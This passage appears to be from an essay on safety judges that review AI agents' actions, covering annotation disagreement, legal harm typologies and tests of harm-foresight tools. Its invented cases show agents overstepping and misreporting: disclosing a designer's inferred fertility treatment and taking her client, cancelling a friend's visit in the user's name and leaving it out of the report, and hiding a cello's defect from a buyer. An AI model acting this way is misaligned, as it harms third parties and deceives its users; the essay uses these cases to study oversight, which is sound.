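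The annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses, and a fifth person decided those cases. That person judged 57 of them harmful, which brought the total to 124 harmful responses and raised the harm rate from 17.5% of the agreed cases to 23.6% of all cases. If Kim and colleagues had counted a response as harmful only when both annotators said so, they would have left out those 57, or 46% of the harmful responses. The fifth person may have misjudged some cases, but the number of responses counted as harmful still depends heavily on the rule for settling disagreements.

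Li, Mire and colleagues found that people also give intangible harm less weight. Requests that involved child harm, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while features such as psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. This suggests that a request whose only risk is psychological is more likely to fall below a cutoff. It doesn't mean that people approve of psychological harm, because the statistical model considered many features at once.

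Majority voting can widen such a gap. Suppose three people label each case independently and each recognizes a certain harm with probability q. The chance that at least two of them do is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

If three labellers each independently recognize a financial loss 90% of the time, a majority will recognize it 97% of the time, but if each recognizes a lost choice 30% of the time, a majority will recognize it only 22% of the time. Majority voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes about obvious harms but overrules the few labellers who notice less obvious ones. A model trained on these labels would be trained to treat 78% of the lost choices as harmless.

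Annotators who are outvoted may know more about the harm than the majority. Kim and colleagues found that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own disability. In *PluriHarms*, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful. Either result could reflect better knowledge or greater sensitivity, but a majority vote discards the outvoted judgement whichever explanation is right.

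The Shanghai laboratory guards against part of this by having people review every case in which even one of its four models gives a different verdict. A harm that all four models miss usually isn't reviewed. There is also less protection when the models classify the harm. If one model chooses "psychological" and three choose "privacy", the final label is "privacy".

Models are not interchangeable as judges either. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated judges of chatbot answers and found kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, but more about explosives and chemical weapons. Most of these dangers are tangible, so the models disagree about more than emotional harm.

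Clearer categories can reduce some of the disagreement. For *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators rated how much harm social media posts might cause offline. Their agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added some new ones and rewrote the guidelines. The researchers then stopped trying to raise agreement and published each annotator's labels separately. Separate labels could also help developers of safety judges, who could use them to train a judge to predict what share of people would object to an action. None of these studies used agent trajectories, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown.

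### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A court usually rules years after the event, when lawyers for both sides have gathered documents and questioned witnesses. A safety judge may have only a log and a few seconds to review it. It has less information than a court about what happened and can only predict what will happen next. On evidence alone, it has more reason than a court to be cautious.

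A wrong decision by a safety judge can do much less damage than a wrong decision by a court. A court that recognizes a harm may order a company to pay millions, whereas a safety judge can prompt the user with "Do you want to email all 40,000 members?" and then let the agent continue. Because an interruption is a smaller burden, the safety judge can act on weaker evidence. Courts' high standards make sense partly because their remedies are expensive, so a developer who copies the standards without the remedies has no good reason to be that strict.

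Asking the user works best when the user is the person at risk. The librarian can speak for the library. Because the eldest sister cannot speak for her brother, the judge would have to ask whether he has agreed, or suggest that the agent wait until Sunday. In other cases, asking the affected person would cause a new problem, such as revealing to her that a dossier about her exists.

Developers are also free of the constitutional limits on federal judges. They can count harm to people outside the conversation and add small harms together.

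When courts refuse to recognize a harm, they do so publicly, which is an advantage that safety judges lack. Robins could appeal, the dissenters in *TransUnion* could explain why they thought the majority was wrong, and scholars could collect the cases and criticize them. When a classifier passes a harmful action as safe, the agent carries on. The person affected may never learn that a safety judge reviewed the action, so developers have to look for these mistakes themselves, for instance by having people who did not write the harm list review a random sample of "safe" verdicts.

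### Checks that need no proof of harm

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the nineteenth century that tort law provides remedies for acts "not because they are wrong, but because they are harms". Citron and Solove think modern courts have followed him too far. They would require proof of harm only in lawsuits meant to compensate someone.

This argument suits safety judges better than it suits courts. A safety judge is meant to prevent harm, not compensate anyone, so it never has to measure a loss to set a payment. Some of its checks can simply test whether the agent broke a rule.

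SkillPrivus already contains a few such checks. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues programmed it to treat every password or access key as sensitive, regardless of the model's output. If a skill writes personal data to a temporary folder that any user of the computer can read, and never deletes it, SkillPrivus records the folder as a shared store. Neither check requires evidence that anybody opened the folder or misused the key. To prevent false alarms, another check records that data stayed local when a skill sends it to an address on the user's own machine.

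An agent's judge could have similar rules, such as flagging a payment above the user's limit or a message to someone outside the original conversation. For the headstone order, a rule might be that an agent must not settle a shared matter before the date by which a participant has promised to reply. The judge could check this from the email thread and the order, without predicting how the brother would feel.

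Rules miss whatever nobody thought to write down, and they also catch harmless breaches. Even if the brother had written again on Wednesday to say that any wording would do, a crude version of the rule would still stop the order. Developers should therefore measure how often the judge correctly detects a breach separately from how often a breach matters to anyone. If they count it as an error whenever the judge flags a harmless breach, they bring back the requirement of harm that the rule was meant to avoid.

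The severity of the likely harm should still determine the response, since a trivial breach warrants a log entry but not an interruption.

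## Turning the seven kinds of harm into questions for a judge

A rule such as "do not settle a shared matter before the promised date" covers only a situation that somebody foresaw. Questions based on Citron and Solove's seven kinds of harm could cover more situations, but a judge cannot apply the legal definitions without changes. Some of them mention personal data, and most describe an injury but not how an observer would recognize it in a log.

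### From a legal definition to a question

Suppose an agent is selling its user's cello online and finds a repair bill for a cracked neck among the user's files. When a buyer asks why the price is low, the agent truthfully replies that the owner wants a quick sale but doesn't mention the crack. The nearest legal category is failure to inform, one of the six autonomy harms. A developer could turn that category into a question for a judge in six steps.

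1. List the people whom the action affects, including those who do not use the agent. Here they are the user and the buyer.
2. Name the interest at stake. The buyer has an interest in knowing the condition of the cello before she decides what to pay.
3. Restate the legal definition without "personal information". Citron and Solove define failure to inform as not giving people what they need for informed choices about their personal data or for using their privacy rights. Without the data, it means not giving a person what she needs for a decision she can still make.
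4. Write a question that the judge can answer from the trajectory: "Does the agent keep back something that a person needs for a decision still open to her?"
5. Say what counts as evidence. In this case it is the repair bill, the buyer's question and a reply that omits the repair.
6. Choose a response. The judge can allow the action, ask the user or block it. Asking "Should I mention the repair?" costs the user a few seconds, and the sale can wait.

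The developer should then try the question on a harmless case. The agent also knows the lowest price the user would accept, which the buyer would like to know. Nobody expects a seller to reveal that, but the question as written would flag the agent for withholding it. Adding the condition that the person could fairly expect to be told prevents this false alarm, but it also makes the answer depend on what people expect of a seller.

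Most of the other definitions need less rewriting. Citron and Solove quote the legal scholar Shaun Spencer's definition of manipulation as an intentional attempt to influence someone by exploiting a bias or vulnerability. The judge's question can leave out intent because it does not affect how much the victim is harmed.

### The resulting questions

The following wordings are untested.

| Harm | Question for the judge | Evidence in the trajectory | Usual response to a "yes" |
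|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Could the action help somebody injure a person, or remove something her safety depends on? | Threats, past violence, a stranger asking for an address, a cancelled medical visit | Block |
| Economic | Does anybody lose money, paid-for rights, working hours or a chance to earn? | Prices, contracts, bookings, pay rules | Ask above a limit that the user sets |
| Reputational | Will others think worse of somebody because of what the agent says about her or sends in her name? | Recipients, wording, apparent sender, facts that contradict the message | Ask before sending |
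| Psychological | Would the action probably frighten or humiliate a particular person, or keep interrupting her? | Her own words, efforts to keep a matter quiet, the number and timing of messages | Ask, or block if she has said stop |
| Autonomy | Does the agent take over, distort or cut off a choice in which somebody has a recognized say? | See the next table | Ask the person whose choice it is |
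| Discrimination | Does a trait such as sex, age, health or religion change how the agent treats somebody? | The agent's stated reasons, a plan that changes once the trait appears | Block, and leave the decision to a person |
| Relationship | Does the action break a confidence or commitment that a relationship depends on? | Promises, regular meetings, how long people have known each other | Ask |

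The autonomy question is too general to use alone, so each subtype gets its own.

| Autonomy subtype | Question for the judge | Evidence in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Does the agent attach a penalty to a refusal that the person is free to make? | A threat, or a service withheld until she agrees |
| Manipulation | Does the agent steer a decision by exploiting fear, haste or a weakness? | A false deadline, a plan that mentions the weakness |
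| Failure to inform | Does the agent keep back something that a person needs for an open decision and could fairly expect to be told? | A fact that the agent reads and then leaves out of its reply |
| Thwarted expectations | Does the agent act against a choice somebody has made or a promise she relies on? | An instruction, an agreement, a settled routine |
| Lack of control | Does the agent settle a matter in which somebody else has a recognized say? | Ownership, a shared cost, an offer to reply by a certain day |
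| Chilling effects | Does the action give somebody good reason to stop doing something lawful? | A warning, a list of people who complained, a statement that she will stop |

Court cases help with the evidence column. American courts disagree about whether a single unwanted text message is a harm. The Eleventh Circuit called it a momentary annoyance, while the Seventh Circuit thought a buzzing phone disturbed a person's peace. A safety judge that flagged every unwanted message would interrupt agents constantly. A better sign comes from *Krakauer v. Dish Network* (2019), in which the Fourth Circuit stressed that people had already taken steps to avoid the calls. A request to stop is easy to find in a log, and the judge doesn't have to guess how the recipient feels.

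To assess physical harm, the judge has to look at an action's context. Disclosing a home address can put someone in danger, though many courts treat addresses as harmless. When an anti-abortion group published personal details of doctors who performed abortions, some of the doctors were murdered. Others sued because they feared for their safety, and the court sided with them. An agent can take the same action to send an address to a delivery firm or to an angry stranger, and the judge can tell the two cases apart only by reading the surrounding messages.

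The "good reason" condition in the question about chilling effects follows *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that a person's claim to feel chilled is not enough without a specific present or threatened harm. The condition makes the question stricter than some privacy scholars would like, but without such a limit a judge could answer "yes" for almost any action that makes a record of somebody.

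The responses in the first table are only starting points, since the judge still has to weigh the harm against the drawbacks of interrupting the agent.

### An absent designer's calendar

In an invented case, the manager of a garden-design firm asks an agent to arrange cover for a designer who is away until Thursday. The agent has permission to read everyone's work calendar. It sees that the designer's calendar lists early appointments every other morning at the address of a fertility clinic, and a reminder to collect injections. It concludes that she is having fertility treatment. It tells the nine people on her team that this is why she is away, and asks who can take over her site visits. Then it permanently moves her main client, a hotel group she has worked with for four years, to another designer. It gives the reason in its planning note as "further absences likely this year".

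A judge using the Shanghai laboratory's ten harm categories would probably call this trajectory unsafe, which is correct. The message exposes sensitive information, so it fits the privacy category. Moving the client could fit fairness, which covers the distribution of opportunities. But the laboratory's labelling rule allows only one harm per trajectory, and most labellers would probably choose privacy because the leak is easier to see.

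That label could lead to a bad fix. A developer who reads "privacy" might stop the agent from mentioning medical matters in messages. The agent would then say only that the designer is away until Thursday, but it would still take her client from her, and now neither she nor her colleagues would know why.

The seven questions separate the two losses. For the message, the answer on psychological harm is "yes", because the designer had recorded the appointments without naming the treatment, which suggests she wanted to keep the treatment private. Reputational harm is also likely, because some colleagues may now think she is less committed. The answer on lack of control is "yes" because she had a recognized say in whether her team should know.

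Moving the client involves different harms. The planning note shows that the agent allocated work differently because of her treatment, which is discrimination. A four-year working relationship ends, and nobody tells her in time to object. She may also lose income, but the judge cannot tell unless the record shows how the firm pays its designers. The judge answers "no" on physical harm.

Solove's activities describe what the agent did. It combined several calendar entries that revealed little separately, which is aggregation. Telling the team was disclosure. The designer had shared her calendar for scheduling meetings, but the agent used it to predict her value to a client, which is secondary use. She had no chance to correct the prediction, which is exclusion.

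| Step | Shanghai laboratory's harm list | Seven questions | Solove's activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendars | None | None | None |
| Infers the treatment | None yet | None yet | Aggregation |
| Tells the team | Privacy | Psychological, reputational, autonomy | Disclosure |
| Moves the client | Fairness, if the labeller looks past the leak | Discrimination, relationship, autonomy, perhaps economic | Secondary use, exclusion |

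Explaining the whole case requires both the questions and the activities. The activities show that one inference led to both losses, and the questions show that the losses are different and need separate repairs. The agent could repair one by leaving the reason for the absence out of its message, and the other by assigning someone to look after the client until Thursday. It would be better not to infer the reason at all, since the agent needed only the dates of the absence.

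The inference also tests contextual integrity, the account of privacy that compares each flow of information with the norms of its setting. Gajavalli and colleagues argue that this account leaves out information that a system infers from other data. Here the agent had permission to read every entry, so a judge that checked only access would find nothing wrong until the message went out. The criticism does not apply to every version of the account, because the SkillPrivus audit counts deriving a new sensitive attribute as a departure from the norm.

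Choosing a response is harder than the first table suggests, because the response can itself disclose private information. If the judge asks the manager, "May I tell the team that she is having fertility treatment?", the question reveals the treatment to the manager. The judge should instead block the message and say only that the message contains a personal detail the task does not need. For the client, the judge can ask whether the manager wants temporary cover or a permanent change.

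### A standing Thursday visit

The second invented case involves no sensitive data. An electrician studying for an exam asks his agent to find three free hours a week. His calendar contains paid jobs, a gym class he has booked and, every Thursday from four to seven, a visit to a friend and former workmate to repair clocks together. The agent chooses the visit because cancelling it costs no money. It writes to the friend in the electrician's name, saying he can no longer come on Thursdays, and tells the electrician, "Thursdays from four are now free."

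The judge would answer "yes" to three questions. The electrician asked for time but never said what he would give up for it, so the agent made a decision that was his to make (lack of control). The agent's report left out the cancelled visit, which he could have fixed with a phone call that afternoon if he had known (failure to inform). The agent also ended a weekly commitment that a friendship partly depended on (relationship).

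Other answers are less certain. The friend may think worse of the electrician for dropping him with a two-line note. He may also be hurt, but the record doesn't show how much the visits matter to him. The category of thwarted expectations partly fits, since the visits were a settled routine, but a friend has no right to insist on them.

Nobody is injured, loses money, or is treated differently because of a personal trait. In American law, people can sue for loss of consortium, mostly over the lost company and support of a spouse. Citron and Solove describe this claim as a way of turning lost time together into an economic harm, but they add that courts have not extended the idea to lost quality time in general. A safety judge can record the lost visits under relationship harm, so it doesn't need to recast them as an economic loss.

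Hardly any of Solove's activities fit this case. The agent read the calendar at the electrician's request and used it for planning, its normal purpose. It told the friend nothing private. Distortion might fit, because the note implied a decision the electrician had not made. Intrusion does not fit, because the friend's problem is that he is now left alone on Thursday afternoons.

Decisional interference comes closest. Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024) suggest in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, an interview study of 13 chatbot users, that it could also be called "decision-making or manipulation", a broader name that would cover the electrician's choice about his free time. But they still connect the interference to pressure on people to reveal information, and the agent put no such pressure on anyone. None of the activities matches the friend's loss, because Solove was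 cataloguing ways to disturb privacy and the agent deprived the friend of company.

The Shanghai laboratory's list works better here than Solove's. Its category for reputational and interpersonal harm includes damage to social relationships, and its failure mode for unconfirmed actions covers the agent's failure to ask the user. The seven questions make it clearer who lost what, which affects the response. The judge should have the agent ask the user before it writes to the friend: "The easiest slot is your Thursday visit. Shall I cancel it or look at the mornings?"

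If the electrician chooses to cancel, the judge should allow it. His friend still loses the visits, but people are entitled to see less of their friends. Unlike in the headstone case, the user's approval is enough here.

### Where the questions go wrong

People sometimes give consent that isn't recorded in the log. The garden designer may have told the manager over lunch that the team could know about her treatment, and that she wanted to hand over the hotel group. The trajectory would be the same as if she hadn't consented, and the judge would raise a false alarm. A log can also contain a cheerful "fine by me" from somebody who felt unable to refuse, in which case the judge could miss a harm.

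Asking often solves the problem if the agent asks the right person without revealing anything. It could write to the designer, "Is there anything you would like the team to know about your absence?" That message is safe even if somebody else reads it.

Several of the questions also depend on norms, through phrases such as "recognized say" and "fairly expect", and groups differ about those norms. Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 students about 14 harms that might follow when an AI system infers personal data and uses it to predict who will drop out of a course or who should get a job. Female, older and non-white participants generally expressed more concern than male, younger and white ones, although the harms that worried them varied with the data and the setting. For example, participants expected biased decisions if a system used creativity or motivation in education, but not if it used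 them in hiring.

A developer who sets a single threshold therefore adopts one group's norms, probably those of the people who labelled the training data. Letting users adjust the threshold would help with harms to themselves, but it would be a poor solution for harms to others, because the manager's relaxed attitude to medical gossip should not determine what happens to the designer.

Other harms don't show up in a single trajectory. Citron and Solove describe online mobs that do harm through the total number of their abusive posts, which makes it hard for a court to say how much harm each person caused. Agents could cause similar harm that is harder to notice. If 300 firms used the same agent and its planning notes mentioned only "availability", a judge could answer "no" to the discrimination question every time, even if the agent overall moved clients away from women more often than from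 men.

Finally, one act can receive several "yes" answers. Suppose a judge scores each heading from 0 to 10 and adds the scores. The message about the designer's treatment might get 6 for psychological harm, 5 for reputational harm and 6 for lack of control, for a total of 17. An action that empties somebody's savings account might get 10 for economic harm and 0 for everything else. The message would then rank as much worse, mainly because the typology has more headings for that kind of injury.

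Gajavalli and colleagues found that people who expected one of their 14 harms tended to expect the others too. Their study concerns expectations and uses a different list of harms, but it suggests that three "yes" answers about one message should not count as three independent findings. The judge could name every heading that applies but score each loss once. The designer's embarrassment would then count as one loss and her missing client as another.

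### Do lists of harms help people notice more?

All of this assumes that a better list leads to better detection. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people trying to foresee the harms an AI product might cause. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 42 Google employees who had experience writing prompts for language models. Each participant first listed harms that an email summarizer might cause, then practised on a different product with one of three aids, and finally listed the harms of an article summarizer without help.

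One aid was a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a taxonomy of 20 harm categories. The other two were versions of Farsight, a tool in which a language model suggests how people might use the product, whom each use would affect and how it might harm them. On average, the 14 participants who had practised with the guide listed 0.14 fewer harms than before, while those who had used the full version of Farsight listed 2.42 more and those who had used a lighter version listed 3.00 more.

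This result suggests that a list alone may not be enough, but the guide had some benefits. Several participants called the taxonomy a "mental checklist", and after using the guide, more of them considered people whom a product affects indirectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some participants, because three listed noticeably fewer harms afterwards. They tested whether each group's change differed from zero but did not directly compare the changes between groups.

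The 28 participants who used both the guide and one version of Farsight allow a more direct comparison. They produced about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide, partly because the model wrote many of the harms and participants only had to select the ones they agreed with.

An aid that produces more harms also does not necessarily produce better ones. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. The average scores did not differ significantly between the aids. But the raters barely agreed (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the ratings were probably too noisy to reveal a modest difference in quality.

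Participants also disagreed, especially about whether to count harms to people who do not use the product. When Farsight suggested that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some participants thought this was an important point, and others refused to count it as a harm because those students do not use the app. Some people will object for the same reason to the first step of the translation procedure, which lists everyone the action affects.

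*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the legal lists by using the twelve privacy risks that an earlier study of AI incidents had adapted from Solove's sixteen problems. In the experiment, 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts each assessed an imaginary product, either an AI assistant that summarizes meetings or a feature that picks the audience for a social media post. All had the twelve risks and a structured worksheet or its interactive equivalent. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4.1.

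Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which group had written them. On a scale from 1 to 6, the risks from the group with suggestions averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for the other group. Some participants had accepted GPT-4.1's text unchanged, so the ratings partly reflect the model's work.

Suggestions improved the assessments in the experiment. The results cannot show what the taxonomy contributed, because every participant had it, or whether people noticed more risks, because Lee and colleagues asked each participant for exactly three.

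Privy's model writes an example of each of the twelve risks for every product, and the practitioner decides which are relevant. A safety judge that worked this way would find every kind of privacy risk in even a routine purchase of office supplies. The questions should therefore make "no" an ordinary answer and require the judge to cite a step in the trajectory for every "yes".

The two experiments, the SkillPrivus audit and the Shanghai laboratory's tests did not use the Citron–Solove typology in a judge that reviews an agent's actions while it works. None of them measured how the typology would change such a judge's recall or false-positive rate, so the seven questions remain a proposal.

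The experiments do offer some guidance on how to test it. Farsight's results suggest that people learn more from examples tied to a particular product than from a page of categories, and the same may be true of a model. A developer could compare a judge's existing harm list with two extended versions, one that adds only the seven headings and one that adds the full questions with worked cases. People who had seen none of the lists would need to label the test trajectories. The trajectories should also include harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, such as a designer who asked to hand over her client and an electrician who was glad to give up his Thursdays.
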